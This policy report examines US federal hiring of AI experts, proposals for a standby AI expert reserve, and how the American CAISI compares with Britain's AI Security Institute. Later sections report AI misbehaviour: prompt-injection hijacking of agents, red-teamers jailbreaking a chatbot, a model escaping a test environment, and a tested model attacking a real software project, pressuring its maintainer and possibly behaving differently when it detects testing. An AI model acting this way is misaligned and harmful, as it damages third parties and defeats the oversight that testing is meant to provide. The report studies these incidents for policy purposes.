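Nobody has published a count of the fellows who work on AI. If the 500 who had started by November had the same mix of roles as the June lists, about 115 would be data analysts, 235 software engineers and 150 project managers. Some software engineers will build AI systems and some data analysts won't, so the number of AI specialists could be well above or below 115. OPM could get a count by asking agencies what each fellow is doing.

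Probably very few Tech Force recruits test frontier models or judge how dangerous they are. The Institute for Law & AI noticed that the programme's materials focused on modernising old systems and did not list AI evaluation as a project. It argued that including such work would help recruitment, because engineers can't easily get experience of classified national-security testing anywhere else. This seems right, and the work would be easy to add. But recent graduates would need a lot of supervision to do it well, and Tech Force mostly doesn't recruit the senior specialists best able to provide it.

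This is consistent with OPM's goals for the programme, which were to modernise government technology and speed up the use of AI. A good software engineer can do both without being able to evaluate a model. But the 500 fellows can't all be counted as the AI experts the 2021 commission said the government lacked.

### Offshoots and hiring targets

Tech Force has also begun to split into smaller programmes. OPM and NASA launched NASA Force in March 2026 to recruit for the space agency, and OPM added a general cybersecurity track in April after agencies asked for one.

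The Pentagon's version, War Force, followed at the end of June. It aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems (Jamison (2026), in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). War Force is closer to an AI programme than the main lists are, although the Pentagon describes its purpose more broadly, as automating and improving government technology (Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*).

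In November, Kupor said more department-specific tracks were coming. These are somewhat less efficient than recruiting for every department at once, but a department that has helped design its own track may be more willing to find the money, desks and security staff for its recruits. A lack of these had been holding the programme up.

In its staffing guidance of 30 July 2026, OPM told agencies to reserve posts and payroll money for technologists, and recommended filling those posts through Tech Force and the CyberAI scholarship. Graduates of the scholarship had struggled to find federal posts during the 2025 cuts, and 549 people from the program were waiting in OPM's June pool.

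The guidance also sets government-wide targets. At least 33% of external hires should be early in their careers, and agencies should fill at least 60% of external competitive-service jobs from shared lists, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. Agencies had to submit staffing plans by 30 September.

Neither target requires an agency to hire anyone who understands AI. An agency could meet the first by hiring junior accountants. Tech Force fellows don't seem to count towards the second, because they are in the excepted service. Still, the 60% target could help indirectly if it gets personnel offices used to hiring from candidate lists compiled by others.

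### Who pays?

At the advertised salaries, 1,000 fellows cost agencies $150 million to $200 million a year before benefits. Mahmood's proposed subsidy of $50 million would cover between a quarter and a third of that. If the programme grew to 2,000 people, the subsidy would cover between an eighth and a sixth.

A subsidy might still help agencies that want fellows but have no spare payroll money. The Presidential Management Fellows programme charged agencies $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks deterred some of them. If a fee of that size affected hiring, a subsidy of $50,000 per fellow should too.

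Section 1106 of the House defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 includes a related pilot. Such a bill can approve a pilot, but the money usually has to come from a separate spending law. Mahmood also wants a part-time Tech Force Reserve, which the Pentagon would try first.

### Managers who keep their shares

The most disputed part of Tech Force is its use of managers from partner companies. Technology companies pay senior staff much of their income in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares delivered over several years. A manager who took leave to work for the government might keep receiving these shares, but federal law generally bars outside pay for government work.

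At the launch, Kupor said that managers would not have to sell their stock and that OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues". Five weeks later, OPM asked the Justice Department whether the law on outside pay allowed the arrangement. OPM has since called that law an "existential challenge" for the programme.

On 3 March 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion concluding that receiving previously earned stock units during government service does not in itself break the law, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). The department also argued that ethics rules should not create unnecessary obstacles to recruiting qualified people, MeriTalk reported.

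In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), an OPM spokesperson said the opinion brought "much-needed clarity" and would help the government recruit top people for temporary service. The spokesperson expected it to matter mainly for the more than 100 managers OPM planned to borrow, and much less for the early-career fellows.

Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), remained concerned and asked Nextgov/FCW why the government was replacing its existing workforce with people who might "still be beholden to an outside employer".

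The usual conflict-of-interest law limits the danger, because it also covers matters that affect the finances of a fellow's outside employer. The Commerce Department requires a detailed check of each industry nominee's duties. For instance, a manager on leave from a cloud company could not help decide whether to renew that company's contract. But the partners include many of the largest suppliers of software and computing power, so a manager who must stay out of everything involving their employer may have trouble running a modernisation project.

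The law also does little about an early-career fellow who only hopes to work for one of the partners afterwards. Tech Force encourages that hope, since a job in industry is part of what it offers recruits. Agencies would be wise to keep fellows out of decisions about which partner's products to buy, though it would be unfair to assume that fellows will favour future employers, and plenty of other officials leave for companies they once dealt with.

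So far, few of the borrowed managers who were supposed to lead the fellows have arrived. OPM had about 15 candidates in late May, and the first was due to start at OPM itself in early June. Fellows who arrived before then had no borrowed manager.

Kupor also faces a complaint about his own finances. Before joining the government, he was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026, CREW asked OPM's inspector general to examine his financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner (*Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest*, 2026). If the inspector general upholds this allegation, the Justice Department's opinion on managers' shares will not excuse Kupor's conduct.

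## Expert reserves, faster clearances and exchanges with industry

Tech Force planned to bring in managers on leave from technology companies. Under other proposals, the government would borrow experts for only days or weeks, when something goes badly wrong with an AI system. The most detailed is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which the Institute for Law & AI wrote with two other research groups and released in November 2025. Seven months later, President Trump told OPM to start work on a reserve of outside AI experts.

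### The argument for borrowing

The Institute for Law & AI argues that a permanent staff of several hundred specialists would cost too much and that federal pay ceilings would probably make it impossible anyway. It also doubts that an administration trying to shrink the workforce will hire them. Because AI changes quickly, the people who know the newest systems are mostly the ones building them. A reservist stays up to date through her normal job, at no cost to the government.

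The argument about cost is weaker than the one about skills. Market salaries for the 480 experts in Mahmood's plan would be a small expense for the federal government, so pay ceilings are a bigger obstacle than the money. But an engineer who leaves a leading lab for a government office loses daily contact with unreleased models, which no salary can replace.

The proposal covers only emergencies, and its authors agree that the government also needs permanent staff. They describe seven crises that they consider plausible within two to five years:

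- A company releases a model that can work out secret details of US spy satellites' coverage from public information.
- A Pentagon system that monitors military threats raises unfounded alerts and bypasses the analysts who are supposed to check them.
- A foreign government triggers a hidden backdoor in an AI system that protects critical infrastructure.
- A cyber-espionage agent built by US intelligence agencies breaks out of a test and spreads to other networks.
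- Hackers steal a model with strong biological design skills and put it online.
- Someone gets around a commercial model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and looks for people online who will put it in a reservoir.

The list doesn't give the likelihood of any of these crises. It also includes only crises in which government-coordinated AI experts could add substantially to the existing response, so it can't be used to estimate how often the government would need such people.

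The paper sorts AI security experts into eight groups to show who would be useful: basic safety research, model evaluation, interactions between AI agents, engineering and hardware, defence against attacks on models, application security, data forensics, and risk governance. It also lists the groups that each of its seven crises would require. Model evaluators are on every list. The lists leave out application security entirely, although one crisis starts with a jailbreak and that group's job includes defending against jailbreaks. The paper describes the scheme as a starting point, and it does seem to need revision.

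The result for model evaluators complicates the case for borrowing experts. If every crisis requires evaluators, they are also the people an agency would most want already on staff, testing systems before they fail.

### An engineer needed within a week

The backdoor scenario shows how the hiring rules would work in an emergency. Several regional grid operators share an AI system that watches for cyberattacks. Just after a hostile country invades a US ally, power flows start to fluctuate, but the system reports no problems and no longer flags a type of intrusion it used to catch. The system may be helping the attackers, but switching it off would leave the operators without their automated defences when they most need them.

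Suppose a federal task force wants the machine-learning engineer described earlier to examine the model within a week. She still works for an AI company, owns shares in it and has never had a security clearance.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act does not cover her because she works for a company. The task force could instead hire her as an expert consultant, which nearly every agency can do regardless of where the person works. But consultants may not do the work of an agency's regular employees or fill in during staff shortages, and the agency must check each job against those limits. An agency that already employs a few model testers could therefore find it harder to hire one as a consultant than an agency that employs none.

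The fastest way to hire experts is probably Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring. One exception covers a "critical hiring need" and allows a 30-day appointment that can be extended once for another 30 days. Schedule A hiring normally takes weeks or months, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks an agency could conceivably hire someone under this exception within days or a couple of weeks.

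The agency should also designate her a special government employee. That would exempt her from the ban on outside pay, so her company could keep paying her salary.

The designation doesn't exempt her from section 208 of the federal criminal code, the main conflict-of-interest statute. Section 208 bars her from participating personally and substantially in any particular matter with a direct and predictable effect on her finances or those of her spouse or outside employer. Company shares can create a conflict as soon as she receives them, even if they have not vested.

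If her company built the grid's model, she would be investigating her own employer's product, and the statute would almost certainly keep her out unless she got a waiver. Selling her shares would not be enough, because she would still work there. If a rival built it, she might be able to help. But the task force also has to plan a replacement for the compromised system, and she would have to stay out of the planning if her company could supply one. Agencies would have to consider waivers case by case, which takes time.

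After she goes home, she could also never represent anyone before the government in the same specific matter if the government was a party to it or had a substantial interest in it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology tells its staff that they can't work on such a matter at all after they return. This may be overcautious, but an AI company's lawyers could easily give their engineers the same advice.

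The clearance is the slowest part. The table assumes that the agency starts vetting her immediately and that each step takes the official average time for April to June 2026.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The task force asks for the engineer and the agency starts vetting her |
| 7 | The task force needs her |
| 24 | She passes the preliminary check for a high-risk job and starts work |
| 84 | Her appointment reaches its 60-day limit |
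| 146 | The government decides on her Top Secret clearance |

She arrives more than two weeks late and leaves two months before the decision on her clearance. If she needed only Secret access, she could start on day 11, but her appointment would still end on day 71, before the decision on day 82.

In the meantime, she could see classified material only with an interim clearance. The official figures for preliminary checks don't measure how long interim clearances take. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that an interim clearance can save several months, but that it is of little use at some agencies because they heavily restrict what the holder can do. Access to the most closely held intelligence requires a further approval. The institute estimates that a Top Secret clearance with that approval takes at least six months and often a year or more.

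The agency would surely move faster than average in an emergency, but it would have to speed up appointments, ethics reviews and vetting at the same time, probably for dozens of people.

Preparation would help far more. A consultant who works only when called can stay on an agency's rolls indefinitely, so the agency could appoint, clear and train the engineer years in advance while she kept her regular job. It could then call her on day 0 and have her at work the next day. Only conflicts of interest could not be resolved beforehand, because nobody knows whose model will fail.

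### Loans, contracts and commissions

The routes that don't suit an emergency can still work for planned projects. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The nonprofit can agree to keep paying the person's full salary. A loan can last two years and be extended once, by up to two more. The paperwork typically takes three to six months, so an agency that wanted these people in a crisis would have to sign the agreements beforehand.

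Congress created a similar scheme for companies, the Public-Private Talent Exchange, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017. It lets company employees work temporarily at the Pentagon, but they must stay at least three months, and civilian agencies can't use it. The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress either to open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies or to create a separate exchange for AI security experts.

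To limit corporate influence, it suggests that Congress could shorten the assignments, require agencies to report them, and bar borrowed staff from writing rules or making policy. It warns that requiring a declared emergency would prevent agencies from recruiting in advance and might lead them to stretch the meaning of "emergency".

Agencies can also contract with the engineer's company instead of hiring the engineer. Contractors' staff are generally exempt from the personal conflict-of-interest rules that bind federal employees, although the agency still has to make sure the company doesn't gain an unfair advantage over competitors. The engineer might therefore be able to work on a model under a contract even if the rules would bar her from examining it as a federal employee. This is convenient for the task force, but she would still have the same reasons to go easy on her employer.

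A new contract would usually come too late. Choosing a supplier under the ordinary rules can take up to two years, though agencies can skip full competition in cases of "unusual and compelling urgency". With a standing contract, the agency only needs to place an order, but experts told the Institute for Law & AI that even this takes weeks and sometimes one or two months. The more flexible agreements the government used for COVID-19 vaccines are meant for research and prototypes, so they are poorly suited to an agency that only needs people.

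A retainer is probably the best arrangement for a crisis. The agency clears a company's experts and issues their badges in advance, then pays only for the hours they work. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters happen.

The Army has gone furthest in recruiting directly from companies. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. The Army expected each to serve about 120 hours a year. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that a year later the unit took in more executives, including recruits from Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill, and that ethics watchdogs were asking questions about it.

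The watchdogs' concern is reasonable, because Palantir is a major supplier to the Army and a senior executive who gives broad advice on technology can influence far more purchases than an engineer looking for a backdoor. The unit is also a poor template for crisis response. Its members serve 120 hours, or 15 working days, which is less than half the 38 days that the 2021 commission wanted from its civilian reservists, and a chief technology officer is unlikely to be the best person to examine an AI model in detail.

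### Clearing people before they are needed

The government has been overhauling its vetting system since 2018 under a programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Investigators used to re-examine people with clearances every five to ten years. The reform replaces these reviews with continuous automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. It also reduces five levels of investigation to three and is meant to help cleared people move between agencies.

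This should help a reserve once its members have clearances, because they could stay cleared between emergencies and work wherever the government needed them. It helps first-time applicants less. The backlog of investigations has fallen far below its 2018 peak of about 725,000, but the average high-risk case still takes almost twice the 75-day target. Even if the government met that target, the grid engineer would have only nine days of fully cleared work before her appointment ended.

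The Institute for Law & AI proposes that agencies speed up clearances by hiring more investigators, running the different reviews at the same time and issuing more interim clearances. It also proposes that they accept one another's clearance decisions, as they are already supposed to. Someone with an active clearance can wait weeks or months for a new agency to recognise it.

The institute also suggests a common standard for past marijuana use across federal agencies, with shorter look-back periods or more waivers for people whose skills are critical. Most states have legalised marijuana in some form, but some agencies have almost no tolerance for past use, while others overlook it after a few years. A common standard wouldn't speed up investigations, but it might persuade more Silicon Valley engineers to apply.

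Clearing people in advance is the simplest of these ideas and looks cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 500 reservists would cost roughly $2.5 million, plus ongoing training. But the government would be investigating many people it might never call up.

Only US citizens can hold a clearance, and none of these measures would change that. Most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022. The government can sometimes give non-citizens limited access to classified material, but a reserve that depends on clearances would leave out many of the country's best researchers.

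### From reserve corps to presidential memorandum

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that agencies list the AI security experts they already employ, make more use of standby contracts and train their recruiters to recognise AI skills. It also recommends that the government reform clearances and create a better way to hire from companies. Its sixth recommendation is a National AI Reserve Corps, which it thinks may be the only one of the six that could come close to meeting the need by itself.

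Reserve members would come from companies, universities and nonprofits, and would be cleared in advance. They would be special government employees, with job protection like that of military reservists. A permanent office would recruit them and run joint exercises with agencies, perhaps twice a year and alongside the big AI conferences. Former officials especially stressed the exercises, because civilians from different employers may not know who is in charge or how the government handles an emergency.

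Americans for Responsible Innovation and Mahmood have also called for reserves.

President Trump took up the idea in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* dates to 5 June 2026. The memorandum mostly concerns faster adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, but it also directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities and OPM's new talent programmes to recruit technical AI staff.

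A single sentence covers the reserve. It required OPM's director to "initiate efforts to establish", within 120 days, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside the government who would help with AI national-security issues "as needed". The director had to coordinate with the secretary of homeland security and consult seven other senior officials and the relevant intelligence agencies.

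The deadline was 3 October 2026. OPM could have met it by holding a meeting, just as agencies met parts of President Biden's order by "considering" actions. OPM's progress isn't publicly clear. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which might contain more detail.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) goes further than the memorandum and says the President is establishing a reserve of "top non-governmental experts". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, describes the members as private-sector talent. The memorandum's wording would also allow people from universities and nonprofits, who have fewer conflicts of interest.

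The memorandum doesn't say how many people should join, how the government would pay or clear them, or what would justify calling them up. It provides no money, and everything in it depends on Congress appropriating funds. It also can't create new legal powers, so the reserve would have to work under existing law unless Congress passed a new statute.

The lack of a statute may not be the main obstacle to a reserve, because OPM can create a new Schedule A authority for reservists without asking Congress, and agencies can already designate them special government employees. Their employers could keep paying them, so the reserve could start without a new pay scale. Congress would still have to act to give reservists job protection, and the Institute for Law & AI prefers legislation partly because it could allow higher pay.

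The lack of funding is harder to work around, because somebody has to recruit the members, pay for their clearances and organise the exercises. Without these, the reserve would be little more than a contact list. OPM has the expertise to recruit members, but it does not run emergency responses. The institute had suggested housing the reserve in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

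Homeland Security's involvement could also put people off. Several researchers at leading AI companies told the Institute for Law & AI that they would be less willing to join a programme run by the department, because of its bureaucracy and the work it does.

### Borrowing from the companies under investigation

The Institute for Law & AI thinks short technical assignments carry less risk of divided loyalty than longer exchanges, because the experts would solve specific problems and have little opportunity to shape policy or keep favouring their employers.

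This is reasonable for some of the work. But in at least five of the seven crises, a private organisation built or was running the AI system at the centre of events. A technical finding about what went wrong could determine whether the company loses customers or ends up in court. The institute expects companies to see some value in joining the response, partly to limit damage to their reputations.

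Agencies could keep a reservist away from certain files and decisions. That works if the conflict of interest concerns a side issue, such as the replacement contract, but not if she is there because she understands her employer's model, since she would then have to stay away from the model itself.

Employers may also refuse to release their staff. A lender can end an Intergovernmental Personnel Act loan at any time, and one expert told the institute that academics sometimes struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times. In a crisis, a company whose model might have the same flaw would want to keep its best security engineers. Job protection would stop the company from firing an engineer who left to help the government, but she might choose to stay because she thought her colleagues needed her more.

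A reserve therefore shouldn't count on all its members being available, least of all those from the companies involved. It could recruit more people than it expects to need and draw them from many employers. Staff at federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND are probably the easiest to call on, because they more often have clearances and already work with the government. They have less experience with the newest models, so the government would still need the companies' help.

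The memorandum treats reliance on companies as a risk. It criticises past dependence on single vendors and aims to prevent any company from disabling an AI system that the military needs. It also tells agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant waivers for up to a year. An agency could therefore lose its standby contract with the company whose engineers it would most need in an emergency.

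It would be safer for a company's engineers to explain how their model works and for someone without a stake in the company to decide what went wrong. Federal policy already requires agencies to have enough capable employees of their own to evaluate contractors' work and come up with alternatives. Agencies would need the same employees to check a reservist's conclusions, and in the grid crisis those employees would have to be there on day 0.

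## The federal AI testing centre and its British counterpart

Agencies that borrow experts in a crisis still need employees of their own to check the work. The obvious people to ask about AI models work in a small Commerce Department office that tests new models for dangerous abilities, often before release. The office had about 30 staff in August 2026. A similar British office has at least three times as many staff and six to eight times the funding.

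The two governments announced these offices within days of each other in November 2023, and the offices have agreed to share research and testing. Comparing them is probably the best available test of whether more technical staff make a government better at understanding AI. The test is imperfect because politics has held back the American office at least as much as its budget has.

### Two offices, several names

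Both offices began as their countries' AI Safety Institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the renamed institute would study the most serious risks, not bias or freedom of speech.

That June, the Trump administration turned the American office into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the center, described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. For simplicity, this section uses CAISI for the whole period.

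| | CAISI | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Home | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | A directorate of the department, without regulatory powers |
| Yearly budget in 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff in 2026 | About 30 | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
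| Heads in 2026 | Collin Burns (four days), Chris Fall (three months), Arvind Raman (acting) | Adam Beaumont (interim), then Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, gives the same figure for each of the previous two years. President Biden had requested $50 million for fiscal 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, which brings its funding this year to about $15 million.

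Published comparisons with Britain differ because some leave out the loan. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds the loan to CAISI's budget and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

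The gap is about to grow. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. The announcement doesn't give the period the money covers, but the sum is more than CAISI would get from Congress in twelve years at the current rate.

### Who works there

Despite the federal pay limits, CAISI has attracted technical staff whom many in the field rate among the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer. In July, Transformer listed Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models, as CAISI's head of AI safety.

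Britain's AI Security Institute, which presents itself as a start-up inside government, has recruited more senior people from the same companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Beaumont, the interim director, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

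Some people who could earn much more at a leading lab will work for a government if the job is interesting enough. But the two offices have well under 200 technical staff between them, which is too few to show how many others would do the same.

Keeping such people is a separate problem. Christiano had left his post as CAISI's senior technical adviser by late August, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. A policy expert told Gold that the centre needed one who was technical, politically savvy and well known enough to attract the right experts.

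### Three heads between April and July

CAISI was little more than a year old when the government began dismissing probationary staff in February 2025, so much of its staff must still have been on probation. GAO's figures on departures from the Commerce Department don't show how many people CAISI lost.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the office. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), however, reports that the Commerce Department said it had decided to go in another direction, and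 cites sources who said it picked Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded.

The accounts disagree about who made the decision, but it probably hurt recruitment either way. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and most people who understand those models well have worked for one of them. If someone can lose the job within a week because a former employer is quarrelling with the White House, a sensible researcher at that company might not apply. Several leaders of the British institute had worked at OpenAI, and by the same standard they would have lost their jobs if ministers had fallen out with the company.

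Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE. He resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

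Britain's AI Security Institute also had an interim director for much of 2026. Beaumont had held the post since September 2025, and by the end of November 2026 the institute had two new directors. But Leung stayed throughout, and the government promoted her to vice-chair and made her security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

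### The White House takes over

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Together, the agreements gave it access to five of the most important developers. CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later. Gold's sources said the White House had asked it to do so because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign.

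Trump signed the order on 2 June. It created a voluntary programme for reviewing powerful models before release, but assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gold reports that the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings.

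There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers could help attackers choose one, and some tests use classified information. But the administration has kept more than test results secret. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the new rules for evaluating models.

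Members of both parties objected to the halt. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, agreed that the NSA should work on the dangers of leading models, but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish where possible. He argued that published findings help outside researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI no longer published tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, although it was supposed to do so, as appropriate, under Trump's AI Action Plan.

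The halt was not complete at first. In July, CAISI and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The rules may have included an exception for Chinese models or for joint work. By November, however, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

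Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that are awkward for the technology industry. Supporters think the move could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The supporters have a point about influence. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models, Mythos and Fable, over concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between the President's chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, business leaders and others with access to Trump. If the office had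 been closer to those people, they might at least have considered its findings.

CAISI's independence is also at risk, but keeping it in the Commerce Department would not remove that risk. Burns's removal, the deleted announcement and the pause in publication all happened while CAISI still formally reported to Commerce.

The British institute is also close to the head of government. Leung was the Prime Minister's AI adviser while serving as the institute's chief technology officer. The institute has still continued to publish its findings, including some that are uncomfortable for ministers and companies. Publication may therefore protect a testing office better than distance from politicians does, because published findings are harder to suppress.

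### What the two teams found

CAISI's best-known public work is on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro. For this kind of testing, someone has to attack the model and judge whether the attack worked, so reading the company's marketing material isn't enough. Budd used the DeepSeek findings to argue for letting CAISI publish. It's less clear whether any business dropped DeepSeek because of them.

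AI agents are systems that take actions on a computer with little supervision. An attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it reads. CAISI's 2025 research showed that a hijacked agent could run unauthorised code, steal files and send convincing phishing messages to the victim's contacts. Mahmood cites this research in calling for federal guidance on using agents safely, since some agencies have delayed or abandoned them for lack of such guidance.

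In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write cyberattack tools or carry out attacks. Khanna quoted this finding in August and asked the Commerce Department what it planned to do. By then an outside researcher had reported that the same model had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet.

The British institute's findings reach the people who can fix the problem more often than CAISI's do. Its staff try to break models' safeguards before or soon after release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, then using their own algorithm when it refused. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found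 by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

This is the most direct comparison of the two teams' work, and it favours Britain. But it covers only a few models, all from around the time the White House was telling CAISI to keep quiet. CAISI may have found problems that the companies could not publicly credit it for finding.

Britain's AI Security Institute also does research that isn't tied to one company's release. It found that the hacking abilities of two leading open models, which anyone can download, matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A shorter gap leaves less time to act before a dangerous ability becomes freely available. The institute has also published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

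The institute's most visible advice so far came at the end of November 2026, when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They thought, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

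Burnham received the letter on 29 November and quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham set out four principles for talks during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. He also credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative predecessor, with founding the institute.

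The speech has not yet become policy, and Burnham said he had also been talking to AI companies and other leaders. Still, the Prime Minister used his own officials' technical judgement within a day of getting it, and published it. CAISI's test of the Anthropic model had much less effect, although the US government was about to make a bigger decision.

### A test with a real target

In July 2026, the British institute's cyber test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went wrong. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The British institute said that no harm resulted. The Institute for Progress considered the incident similar to, but less complex than, one OpenAI had reported that month, in which unreleased models broke out of a test environment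 and attacked other organisations.

The institute then investigated its own failure and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It replayed the scenario with some details changed. In one version, it told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and the model attacked just as often. When the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful.

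This finding suggests that the model did not attack simply because it mistook the target for part of an exercise or could not recognise the harm. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may be better behaved or just better at spotting a test. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own published assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

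Few government offices could have done this analysis, which required staff to rebuild the test, decide which details to vary and interpret a model's behaviour across many runs. But the same office had also let a model with its safeguards off reach a stranger's project. Testers have good reasons to turn safeguards off and give a model some access, since a model that refuses every request and can't reach anything won't reveal much about what it can do. Such tests need people to monitor and contain them as well as people to design them.

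That is a reason to hire security engineers as well as model testers. It also applies to CAISI, which has 30 people and so can spare fewer for monitoring.

### What would more money buy?

CAISI's $15 million budget comes to about $500,000 for each of its 30 staff, which has to cover computing and other costs as well as salaries. The amount per person is a rough way to compare the proposals for a larger budget.

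| Budget or proposal | Amount per year | Staff at about $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026, including the loan | $15 million | 30 |
| House bill | $20 million | 40 |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | 100–200 |
| Institute for Progress | $84 million | 168 (its own plan has 184) |
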